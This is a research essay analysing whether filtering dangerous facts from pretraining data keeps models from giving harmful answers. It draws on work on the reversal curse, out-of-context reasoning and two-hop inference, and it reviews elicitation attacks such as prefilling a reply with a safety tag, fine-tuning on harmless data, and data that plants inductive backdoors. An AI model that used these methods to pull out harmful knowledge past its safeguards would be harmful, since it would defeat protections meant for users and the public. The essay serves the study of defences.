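That explanation mixes two kinds of loss. The model is bound to do worse on questions about dangerous side effects, because the filter deleted the answers. A loss on questions about safe outcomes would be more interesting, because it would mean that deleting dangerous facts had damaged the model's knowledge of harmless ones.

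Some arithmetic shows how much of the drop could be automatic. Let $s$ be the share of permitted questions that ask about dangerous side effects. If the original model did equally well on every kind of question, and the new model lost all the side-effect answers and nothing else, its accuracy would be

$$73.46\% \times (1 - s).$$

The permitted questions are of three kinds: forward questions about safe outcomes, forward questions about unsafe outcomes, and reverse questions about safe outcomes. If the three kinds counted equally, $s$ would be one third and the predicted accuracy would be 48.97%, which is lower than the measured 53.89%. On this assumption, the deleted answers account for the entire drop, and there is no sign of other damage.

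If $s$ were smaller, with only a tenth of the questions concerning dangerous side effects, the predicted accuracy would be 66.11%, and about 12 points of the drop would be collateral damage. Collateral damage would be zero at a share of about 27%. Li and colleagues list 500 test questions per class, which suggests equal thirds, but they also say the test set keeps the proportions of safe and unsafe queries in the full data. Separate scores for the three kinds of question would show how much of the drop is collateral damage.

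A developer should treat the loss of the deleted facts differently from damage to neighbouring subjects. The developer can work out in advance which facts the model will lose, and might accept that loss for a specialised subject that few users need. Damage to neighbouring subjects is much harder to predict. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering one domain can substantially affect a model's capabilities in another, and the combined score from MedSafetyWorld does not help to answer it.

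### Which safe text supplied the harmful answers?

Li and colleagues attribute the harmful answers to generalisation from safe data. The most natural reading is that the model combined forward statements about harms with practice in reversing harmless statements. But the answers could also have come from passages in the corpus that mention a compound and an outcome together.

These co-occurrence passages very probably included dangerous pairs. The recipe for the corpus restricts reverse passages to safe outcomes but doesn't restrict co-occurrence passages in this way. The list of settings also uses the word "safe" for the reverse passages but not for the co-occurrence ones. For single links, the program wrote about four co-occurrence passages for every ten forward ones, an average of 560 for each link between a drug and an outcome. For links involving two compounds, it wrote eight for every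 ten.

The order of the names inside these passages is important. "Drug B leads to heart failure" trains the model to raise

$$p(\text{heart failure} \mid \text{drug B}),$$

the probability of the effect given the cause. An attacker needs the opposite quantity,

$$p(\text{drug B} \mid \text{heart failure}),$$

to be high. A passage as bland as "Topics covered in this file: heart failure, drug B" raises it directly. If half of the 560 passages put the outcome first, the model would have had 280 lessons in each dangerous association. The sample passages that Li and colleagues print illustrate their four categories of forward and reverse statements, so they do not reveal which order the co-occurrence passages usually follow.

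The main result holds despite this objection. The stated rule permits co-occurrence passages, so the model still got its harmful answers from permitted text. But the objection affects the explanation, and therefore the advice to developers. If the harmful answers came mostly from co-occurrence passages, a developer could look for text that mentions a dangerous substance near the harm it does and remove or reorder it, which would be tedious but possible. If the model instead combined forward facts with a general skill of finding causes, the only text to remove would be the facts themselves.

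None of the five settings separates these explanations. Li and colleagues did not report a model trained without the dangerous co-occurrence passages, or one trained without the reverse statements about safe outcomes. Each would be informative:

| Change to the filtered corpus | If harmful answers persist | If harmful answers mostly disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Also remove co-occurrence passages about unsafe outcomes | The model can turn the forward facts round | The model had mostly learned the dangerous associations directly |
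| Also remove reverse statements about safe outcomes | The model did not need them as practice in pretraining | The harmless reverse statements taught the skill |

The second change would need care, because post-training also includes reverse questions about safe outcomes and could teach the skill by itself. Something in the corpus beyond the forward statements probably contributed, because language models that learn a fact in one direction often fail to produce it in the other, a weakness researchers call the reversal curse.

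### Two descriptions of the harmless fine-tuning

After fine-tuning on harmless examples, the filtered model gave harmful answers 43.20% of the time, compared with 30.60% when the start of its replies was written for it. How much this result adds to the case depends on what the harmless examples were, and the paper's appendix gives two conflicting descriptions of them.

Li and colleagues say in explaining their tests that they fine-tuned the models on safe data in the reverse direction, which would mean questions that start from a safe outcome and ask for its cause. But when they explain how they built the data, they describe forward examples, in which a pair of compounds leads to an outcome and these links did not appear in post-training. They list 5,000 samples, which the model went through three times.

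If the examples were reverse questions, the fine-tuning would have trained the model in the operation that the attack requires. It would also have rewarded the model for answering questions of the form "what causes this?", which post-training had taught it to refuse when the outcome was unsafe. Either effect could raise the score. The dangerous facts would still have to come from pretraining, but the attacker would have taught the model part of the skill, so the 43.20% score would overstate what the model could do when pretraining ended.

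If the examples were forward pairs, which ask for the joint effect of two drugs, the result is stronger evidence against the filter. Such examples give a model no practice in finding a single drug that causes a given harm. Their most plausible effect is to make the model less likely to refuse, so any correct harmful answers would come from an ability it already had. However, the description does not limit these pairs to safe outcomes, so some examples may have repeated dangerous facts, although facts about pairs are of limited use for questions about single drugs.

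The same doubt applies to the 62.00% for the rewritten corpus. It does not apply to the results from writing the start of the model's reply, because that attack does not change the weights and so teaches the model nothing. The smaller figure, 30.60%, is better evidence for the claim that safe text can give a model a harmful ability.

### Harm in two steps

Li and colleagues also built a two-step version of the world, in which drug compounds act through intermediate changes in the body, called mediators, such as "limbic aberrant airway sensitivity". This version has 10,000 compounds, 8,500 mediators and 1,500 outcomes. Each compound causes one mediator. In a complete chain, written $(a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2, c)$, compound $a_1$ causes mediator $b_1$, compound $a_2$ causes mediator $b_2$, and the two mediators together cause outcome $c$.

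The forbidden question names an unsafe outcome and asks for two compounds that would produce it. To answer, a model has to infer a pair of mediators from the outcome, then a pair of compounds from the mediators. Although the corpus is described as "safe data", it contains information that helps with this.

| Part of a chain that ends in an unsafe outcome | Stated forward? | Stated in reverse? |
|---|---|---|
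| One compound and its mediator | Yes | Yes |
| Two compounds and their two mediators | Yes | Yes |
| Two mediators and the unsafe outcome | Yes | Yes in the written recipe, apparently no in the list of settings |
| Two compounds and the unsafe outcome | Yes | No |

The written recipe withholds reverse statements only for complete chains. On that reading, the corpus could contain invented passages such as "heart failure arises from slowed valve signalling together with raised salt retention" and "slowed valve signalling together with raised salt retention can be traced to drugs P and Q". A model could join these to reach the harmful answer without reversing any fact. However, the list of settings labels reverse statements about such links "safe", which suggests that the program wrote them only for safe outcomes. In that case, the model would have to reverse the link between the outcome and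 the mediators before it could complete the chain.

The two versions of the world may test different abilities. The one-step world tests whether a model can use a fact in the opposite direction. The two-step world, if the written recipe is right, tests whether it can connect two statements that already point the right way, which is closer to the case of the gardening page and the heart clinic leaflet. The two-step world may also be an easy form of this task, because its printed reverse passage goes from a condition to two mediators and then to two compounds. A model that imitates this layout writes down the middle step before it needs it, so it only has to do one lookup at a time.

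Li and colleagues report two-step results for only two models, both of which had learned in post-training to write verdicts on the safety of their own replies. One had seen no such verdicts in pretraining, so it is more useful for judging an ordinary corpus. When the tester began this model's reply with the tag that marks a reply as safe, the model gave correct harmful answers to 64.20% of the questions. Of nearly 50 million possible pairs of compounds, roughly nine cause an average outcome, so a random guess would succeed about once in five million attempts.

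In the one-step world, a model with the same kind of training reached 44.20% with the same opening. The written recipe could explain the surprising result that two steps were easier than one, because it gives the two-step model both halves of the harmful answer in the right direction, while the one-step model has to reverse a link. But the comparison isn't clean, because the two worlds also differ in the number of phrasings per link and the amount of post-training. Li and colleagues also found the two-step world too unstable to use for the fine-tuning attack.

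The rate of harmful answers depended heavily on how the reply began. When the tester began it with "The" instead of the tag, the rate fell from 64.20% to 2.20% for the two-step model and from 44.20% to 25.60% for the one-step model. The tag works especially well on these models because they have learned to produce a judgement of a request before answering it, and the tag supplies a favourable one. An evaluator who had tried only "The" on the two-step model would have concluded that it was almost incapable of answering, even though it could produce a correct pair of drugs for nearly two thirds of the questions when the reply began with the tag.

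## When can a model use a fact in the reverse direction?

The filtered model in MedSafetyWorld named a correct drug for almost a third of the harms in the test, which seems to contradict the well-known experiments in *The Reversal Curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained language models on statements of the form "A is B" and then asked for A given B. The models almost never answered correctly. If that were true of every fact, a developer could safely leave "drug B leads to heart failure" in a corpus, because a request that started from heart failure would never bring up drug B.

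Both results can be right, because the models trained on different kinds of text. Later experiments have shown fairly clearly which differences matter.

### Three experiments from 2023

In the first experiment, Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, so that no model's earlier training data could include them. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 that put the description first, with 30 phrasings of each. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements can be reversed. The largest version of GPT-3 scored as follows.

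| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder for a description than for a name. A score of zero could hide partial learning, so the researchers also looked at the probability the model assigned to the correct name. It was no higher than for a random name from the training set.

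The second experiment used real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child for only 33% of those pairs, even with ten tries at each. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. However, Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

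The third experiment trained some Llama-1 models on instructions that gave a question and then the answer to use, and others on instructions that gave the answer first. When later asked the questions, the first group answered more than 80% correctly and the second less than 7%, which was probably no better than chance.

### Why training works in one direction

For a short text that names a drug $a$ and then its effect $c$, leaving out the words between them, the training loss is

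$$-\log p(a) - \log p(c \mid a).$$

The second term trains the model to produce the effect after the drug, but neither term trains the reverse order. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same explanation: each prediction uses only the text to its left, so the training signal runs in only one direction.

Probability theory might seem to supply the missing direction, since Bayes' rule says that

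$$p(a \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid a)\,p(a)}{p(c)}.$$

The rule works for someone who treats "drug B leads to heart failure" and "heart failure can be caused by drug B" as statements of the same fact. But a language model assigns probabilities to text, and the two sentences are different text, so it can assign a very high probability to the first and a very low one to the second without inconsistency.

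Training a model on "A is B" usually doesn't teach it "B is A" as a side effect, even though all the text adjusts the same weights. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this training may change the model's internal representation of A to include information about B. It need not add information about A to the representation of B, because the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

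Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a very small one-layer model. One block of the model's weights links each A to its B, and another links each B to its A. Training on forward statements sets the first block correctly but leaves all the candidate answers with equal weight in the second, so a reverse question gives every A the same score. The proof relies on simplifications, such as representing "wife of" as the exact opposite of "husband of", and large models may behave differently.

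*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes another cause of the reversal curse: models represent the same concept inconsistently and confuse it with other concepts. A model's internal representation of a drug when it reads the name at the start of a sentence may then have little in common with the one it uses to predict that name. The paper's redesigned models overcame the curse, but only with help tailored to the task.

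### What helps and what doesn't

With ordinary training, showing a model other facts in both directions has repeatedly failed to teach it to use a fact in reverse. Berglund and colleagues tried this with 30 extra facts, which is perhaps too few to teach a general pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, always starting with the name, and trained models to answer reverse questions about half of them, such as who was born on a given date in a given city. On the other half, the models scored close to zero, even when the question included all six details from the biography and asked only for a first name.

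Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, used an even easier test. Their artificial world had 20,000 facts, built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The model saw 19,800 of them in both directions and the other 200 only forwards. It still scored near zero when asked for those 200 in reverse.

Varied phrasing doesn't help either. Berglund and colleagues tried 100 phrasings of each of 100 facts in each group and again got 0.0%. But variety does help with forward questions, where Allen-Zhu and Li report that accuracy rose from 9.7% with one biography per person to 96.6% with five that used different wording and sentence order. A corpus with many versions of a warning will therefore teach the dangerous fact thoroughly, but only in the direction the warnings state it.

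Allen-Zhu and Li did get better results when they moved the name towards the end of the biography, so that some of the details came first. As they point out, the model then no longer has to reverse anything. Models also have trouble reversing facts learned from natural text. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) fine-tuned models on Wikipedia passages, and one of them, Mistral 7B, answered only about 5% of backward questions correctly.

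The reversal curse disappears when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-3 models of every size could reverse a statement in their prompt at least 96% of the time. So they can do the reasoning, but they have trouble retrieving a fact from their weights when the question reverses the order in which they learned it.

Multiple-choice questions remove part of that difficulty. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six models on the same kind of celebrity facts. When the training text put the name first, the models scored no more than 3.9% on reverse questions that required them to produce the name. They scored between 64.8% and 78.3% when they could choose from four names, against 25% for guessing. But when the training text put the description first, they did little better than guessing on the multiple-choice version, even though they could produce the name without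 any options.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' habit of starting from names. When they told four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an answer, the models began with a name in at least 70% of cases. A name among the options can therefore lead the model to recall a fact that it learned with the name first.

Many warnings about drugs have that form. Someone with a shortlist, such as a hospital worker looking into a drug cupboard, could type in the labels and ask which drug causes heart failure. These experiments did not include drugs, but the celebrity results suggest that a model trained on forward statements alone would often choose correctly.

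### Remedies that create a reverse route

Because the problem comes from predicting text only from left to right, researchers have tried other kinds of training. In masked training, the model fills in hidden words in a sentence using the words on both sides. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that this almost eliminated the reversal curse in their artificial world. On the invented celebrities, one masked model scored 86.4%. A standard left-to-right model scored 45.0% after training on passages that were each preceded by a masked copy of the same passage.

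These gains vanished when the researchers never hid the entity that a reverse question would ask for, because the models had to practise producing it. The researchers also found that the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse were about as different as the states for separate facts. This suggests that a model stores the two directions separately, although their comparison could have missed a more complicated link.

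Ma and colleagues kept ordinary training and added sentences that carry no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." With 100 made-up couples, this raised a small model's reverse accuracy from zero to about 50%, but the method is fragile. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but only about 10% for names that the software splits into three tokens. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, and rose from 12% to 55% when weight decay was doubled.

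Researchers developed these remedies to make models better at using facts, but the remedies would presumably work on dangerous facts too. Nothing in a sentence like the one about Alice would cause a safety filter to delete it, and filtering does not determine whether developers use masked training.

### Why newer models seem less affected

Models trained on the open web often answer reverse questions well. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. When it reasoned first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones.

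Newer models may still be unable to reverse some facts. Berglund and colleagues noted that web text repeats useful information in different orders, which can hide the reversal curse. A model may simply have seen a well-known fact in both directions. Rare facts have fewer chances to appear in both, and they were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages, almost as many as from popular ones, but could recall only 63.3% of those it had stored, compared with 84.6% for popular pages.

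A filter that removed reverse statements about harm would put even well-known dangers at this kind of disadvantage, but it would have to catch more than explicit advice. "Heart failure has been reported in patients taking drug B" reads like an ordinary safety notice, and a filter that looks for harmful intent would probably keep it. But the sentence names the harm first, so it trains the model to predict the drug from the harm, which is the prediction an attacker needs.

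### Why MedSafetyWorld's models could answer

The table compares the conditions in these experiments with the filtered corpus in MedSafetyWorld.

| Condition | Effect in other experiments | Present for harms in MedSafetyWorld? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse statements about other facts | None with ordinary training | Yes, about safe outcomes, with similar questions in post-training |
| Many phrasings of the forward statement | None on reverse questions | Yes, 1,400 for each single link |
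| Text that puts the effect before the cause | Allows correct answers | Probably, in passages that only mention both |
| The fact in the prompt | Nearly perfect reversal | No |
| The correct answer among a few options | Mostly correct answers | No |
| Masked training | Large improvement | No |

The corpus clearly provides practice on safe outcomes and varied phrasing, but these two conditions have failed to enable reversal in other studies. Coda-Forno and colleagues offer a particularly close comparison, because their world contained 20,000 facts and MedSafetyWorld contains 20,000 single links. Their model saw nearly all the facts in both directions and still could not reverse the rest.

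The co-occurrence passages are therefore the likeliest source of many of the harmful answers, provided that some of them put the harm first.

This is an inference, because Li and colleagues do not state the word order of these passages and did not train a model on the one-step world without them. The two-step world had no such passages, and a model trained on it still named harmful pairs of drugs. But its corpus may have included reverse statements that led from a harm to the bodily changes behind it, so this result doesn't settle the question. MedSafetyWorld also differs from the other experiments in ways that could have made reversal easier. Each fact appeared in far more phrasings than in any of the others, and a model might need that much variety before practice on safe outcomes carries over to unsafe ones. The test was also easier, because a typical harm had about 13 correct drugs, whereas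 each invented celebrity had a unique description. However, Li and colleagues set weight decay to zero, and weight decay had helped in the work by Ma and colleagues.

If the inference is right, the 30.60% reflects the model's ability to reverse facts less than it first appears, and depends more on how many safe sentences can teach an unsafe association.

### Listing candidates and checking them

A model can also get a reverse answer without having any reverse association in its weights. It needs a chain of thought, which is reasoning that it writes out before it answers. Take the textbook with five drugs, and suppose a model has learned only what each drug does. Asked what causes heart failure, it could write:

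1. Drug A leads to fever relief, so it is not the answer.
2. Drug C leads to fever relief and sleep, so it is not the answer.
3. Drug B leads to heart failure, so it is the answer.

On each line, the model names a drug and then completes a statement in the direction it learned. By the third line, the fact it needs is in its context, and models reverse facts in context almost perfectly.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught this method to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first trained the model on facts about 120 invented celebrities, including 60 whose names always came before their descriptions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to reverse questions about 30 of the 60, and tested the model on the other 30. A version that answered without reasoning failed even with 16 attempts at each question. The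 version that reasoned did well above chance, although a single attempt usually failed, and it scored far below a model with all the facts in its prompt.

One of its successful answers shows how laborious the method is. The question described a record-breaking free-diver who had swum with the mythical Kraken. The model recalled an architect, a hoverboard racer, a mystery writer and more than a dozen others, rejected each one because the description didn't match, and went back to two it had already rejected.

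The method fails if the model never thinks of the right candidate. Chaudhry and colleagues had to guard against this by training the model to produce random names from the list, since it might otherwise never have suggested some of them. A long list makes the problem worse. If $k$ of $N$ drugs cause a harm and the model tries $m$ different drugs at random, the chance that it tries at least one of the $k$ is roughly

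$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k.$$

If 13 of 10,000 drugs cause a harm, as in MedSafetyWorld, a model that tries 20 drugs has about a 2.6% chance of finding at least one of the 13, and a model that tries 500 has about a 49% chance. The MedSafetyWorld models had learned to give short answers and probably did not search this way.

The checks can also go wrong. Chaudhry and colleagues found that models are often unreliable at verifying facts from memory. Even rare mistakes are serious when the list is long. Suppose a model correctly accepts 90% of the drugs that cause a particular harm and wrongly accepts 1% of those that don't. If 13 of 10,000 drugs cause the harm, only about 10% of the drugs it accepts would be real causes, compared with about 98% if two of five drugs cause it.

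These figures assume that the model picks candidates blindly, which is fair for an invented world where names and effects have no connection, but real knowledge is better organised. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that models recall a fact more easily after writing down related ones, so a question about heart failure may well lead a model to recall heart drugs first. They also found that writing extra text helps regardless of its content, apparently because it gives the model more computation before it answers.

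A model can sometimes use a fact in the reverse direction if its training text contains an index, such as verse numbers. When Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 for sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could give the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. With the Bible, it could find the previous verse by recalling the current verse's number, subtracting one and looking up the result, because Bible texts online have numbers both before and after the verses.

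How well forward-only text protects against a harm therefore depends on how many candidates a model would have to check. Ten thousand unfamiliar drugs are a serious obstacle, but a model could easily check thirty products under a kitchen sink, and with enough reasoning it could also check all 435 possible pairs of them one by one.

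## Can a model work out a fact that no training document states?

In the reversal experiments, some training document always stated the fact the question asked for, even if in reverse order. The ostrel seeds are a harder case because no document connects them with heart failure. A gardening page names the drug in the seeds, and a clinic leaflet gives the drug's effect. If a model combined the two, it would have learned a fact that no filter could have deleted, because nobody had written it down.

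Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning. The model draws a conclusion that its training text does not state, using information from training that is absent from the prompt. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives two main examples: inferring a hidden fact from many scattered hints, and combining two facts that the model learned separately. Some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to predict its data. Otherwise it has to happen in a forward pass, the single run through the model's layers that produces the next token.

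### A city and its distances

A developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data may leave indirect evidence for it elsewhere, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can put such evidence together by training models on the consequences of a harmless fact without stating the fact itself.

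They call the hidden fact a latent, $z$. One procedure, $\varphi_T$, uses it to generate training documents, and another, $\varphi_E$, uses it to generate test questions:

$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z).$$

No single document reveals $z$, and the questions look quite different from the documents. The test prompt contains none of the documents, so a model can do well only if it learned $z$ in training.

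In the best-known task, the hidden fact was the identity of a city. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between these cities and others it already knew. The known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, since a close neighbour would have made the task trivial, and the distances contained random errors. One distance places City 50337 on a circle around the known city, a second usually leaves two possible places, and a third leaves one, so the model has to combine several documents.

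The researchers trained ten models on 25,225 examples each, or 5,045 per city. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average. The baseline was how often they gave that same answer when asked about other code names, which would be about 20% for a model that had learned only that the answer was one of the five cities. When asked to pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, the models assigned 57% probability to the right one.

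There is no reason for a filter that checks documents one at a time to remove a distance. The same is true of a dataset that Betley, Cocola and colleagues built for *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*. Its 90 attributes match Hitler's biography but are individually harmless, according to the paper's abstract, which Schneier quotes in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*.

### Coins, functions and their inverses

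The hints can be much weaker than distances. In another task, the models saw only the results of flips of biased coins. Bayes' rule gives the amount that such documents reveal. If the documents are independent once $z$ is fixed, then for two possible values $z_1$ and $z_2$,

$$\frac{p(z_1 \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)}{p(z_2 \mid d_1, \dots, d_n)} = \frac{p(z_1)}{p(z_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(d_i \mid z_1)}{p(d_i \mid z_2)}.$$

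Each document multiplies the odds between two possible values by the ratio of the document's probabilities under them. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 70% of the time. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 8/7 and a tail multiplies them by 2/3, so one flip is weak evidence. Treutlein and colleagues calculate that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Their models were poor at stating the bias outright, but models trained on the 80% coin gave that figure more weight than models trained on the 70% coin did. This difference was enough to classify 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models correctly.

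The functions task used 19 simple arithmetic functions, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. Each function had a meaningless name like "rkadzu", and in most training examples the models had to give the output for a given input. After training, the models could define most of these functions in Python, although no training example had required a definition.

The models could also work backwards from an output to its input, which seems to contradict the reversal curse. The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference. A simple function follows a rule, whereas the link between an invented celebrity and a description is arbitrary, and the models had already learned in pretraining how to invert arithmetic. A model that has learned "add 14" can subtract 14 without having stored the reverse fact. This offers little help with drug names, which usually have no rule connecting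 them to effects. It could matter more for quantities, because a model that learned from ordinary dosage tables how an effect grows with the dose might be able to calculate a dose from an effect.

However, the results were unreliable. The models struggled with functions that both multiply and add, and beat the baseline by only 6% when composing two functions they had learned separately. In a task where the hidden functions had no names for the model to attach its knowledge to, scores were above the baseline but poor. Models' ability to predict a function's values on unfamiliar inputs was also only weakly correlated with their ability to define the function (about 0.16, in a follow-up check under Treutlein and colleagues' post about their paper).

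Putting the training examples in the prompt did not help GPT-3.5, at least when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. With up to 200 examples, it essentially failed at the cities, the coins and a logic puzzle that fine-tuned models could often solve. Reversing a single fact was easy when the fact was in the prompt. Locating a city from noisy distances takes far more evidence, which the fine-tuned models seem to have absorbed during training.

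In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues thought it unlikely that models could yet work out dangerous facts that no training document states. Their test problems were simple and came with specially made datasets, while real hints are scattered through enormous amounts of irrelevant text. They also expected the ability to grow with model size, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Both models are now several generations old, so the expectation of growth has held up better than the reassurance about dangerous facts.

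### New names for old concepts

One reader of the post proposed a more mundane explanation, that GPT-3.5 already had a detailed concept of Paris, including its country and its food. On this view, fine-tuning only had to strengthen the connection between "City 50337" and that concept, and the model could then apply everything else it could do with Paris to "City 50337".

Later work supports this. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on the open model Gemma 3 12B, along with tasks about risky choices. They used a low-compute kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction whatever text the model was reading, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then trained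 only a single such push, called a steering vector. It worked as well as the fine-tuning or better, except in tasks with hidden triggers.

This explanation is incomplete. Fine-tuning every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning on the city and function tasks, which is odd if training only has to attach a label to a concept the model already has. The vectors were also not very similar to the difference between the model's internal state for "London" and its state for the code name, which was the most obvious thing for them to match.

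If the explanation is broadly right, it is encouraging for developers who filter their training data. The hints about Paris worked because the model had already learned about Paris from many other documents. If a developer removes all text about a dangerous substance, the model may have no concept to connect the hints to.

But that depends on whether the dangerous idea is more like a city or a recipe. The same reader pointed out that models can handle concepts that appear nowhere in their training data, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate, by combining familiar parts. A model could assemble a harmful procedure from ordinary steps in the same way. Another reader worried that models could use each inferred pattern to infer the next, building up knowledge that no document contains. So far the experiments support that worry only weakly, because the models were bad at combining even two functions.

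A model can also connect unrelated ideas. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on invented people. Every person had a city, and a fifth also had a language. The models then ranked ten possible answers for the remaining people's languages, with 0 as the top rank. When the languages matched the cities, as French matches Paris, the right answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13.

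The researchers then shuffled the pairs, so that Parisians might speak Japanese. Gemma-2-9B learned the false rule almost as well, with an average rank of 0.19, and the paper reports that about four examples for each pair can be enough. Mistral 7B barely learned it, averaging 2.10, roughly what random guessing among the five languages would give. A model trained on safe text could similarly infer that a harmless plant is poisonous because a few similar plants were, and its answer would sound as confident as a correct one.

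### Joining two facts

The question about ostrel seeds requires a different kind of inference. The model has to link the seeds to drug B and drug B to heart failure, and hints about one link won't supply the other, however many there are. This is called a two-hop question, and drug B is its bridge.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with 693 invented triplets, each consisting of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. For instance, Russ's spouse is Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. For 450 triplets, the training data stated the two facts separately and also included worked examples of the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243, it contained only the separate facts. Each fact and worked example appeared in 30 phrasings,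 for a total of 68,580 questions and answers.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts. They could combine the facts in the 243 new triplets when they used a chain of thought, but performed at chance without one. In the two models that could be examined more closely, the correct city was no more probable than a city from another triplet.

Changing where the facts came from changed the result:

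| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one learned in pretraining | About 20% |

For the last row, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favorite language. The model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real fact about 65% of the time, so it combined the two in roughly three in ten of the cases where it probably had both. A person would do much better, but a shortcut cannot explain the model's correct answers, because no earlier document had linked Nadia to the creator of Scala.

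The complete failure on two invented facts may be due to where the network stores them. A forward pass goes through the layers in order, so the model has to look up Hay in an earlier layer than the one that holds Hay's birthplace. If facts settled in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but the models still failed. Rewarding Llama for representing the bridge internally didn't help either, because it learned to do so only for the training questions.

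They guess that the model represents Hay differently as an output than as an input. When it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce the name as an output, but to look up Hay's birthplace, it needs the name as an input.

Putting the facts in the same document avoids the problem because training then links Russ directly to Showing. This makes success on real questions hard to interpret. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" only because it often saw the country's name near hers. They therefore excluded questions whose first term and answer might have appeared together in training. In a safe-only corpus, a botanical survey that mentions ostrel seeds,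 drug B and heart failure on the same page is therefore a greater risk than the gardening page and the clinic leaflet combined.

### Why the second fact decides

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) located the failure precisely in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The model saw every fact on its own, and it also saw 273,600 two-hop combinations that drew on only 95% of the facts.

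There are four kinds of test question, depending on whether only the first fact, only the second, both or neither had appeared in training combinations. The last column shows results for a modified model with a loop.

| First fact used in combinations? | Second fact used in combinations? | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect, after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training | 97% |
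| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model could start from a fact that it had never combined with another, but it could not finish with one.

To see why, Zhang and colleagues examined the model's internal representations. By the fifth layer, the model had usually worked out the bridge. They then used patching, which here meant replacing the model's representation of the bridge with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. If the model still gave the right final answer, it must have been representing the entity in a consistent form. Early in training, it rarely gave the right answer after patching. Success with patches from the 95% of facts rose together with accuracy on the first row of the table. Success with patches from the other 5% rose later, together with accuracy on the second row. Replacing the representation with random noise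 lowered performance, which showed that the model was using it.

The remaining failures had to come from the second lookup. When a model learns "drug B leads to heart failure" as a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, so the upper layers must look up the second fact. They learn to do this only for facts they had to look up when the model was trained on combinations. Consistent with this, a linear formula almost perfectly reproduced what the upper layers did with single facts, but fitted much worse on two-hop questions. Extra training that gave the upper layers the neglected facts as internal representations also improved the results.

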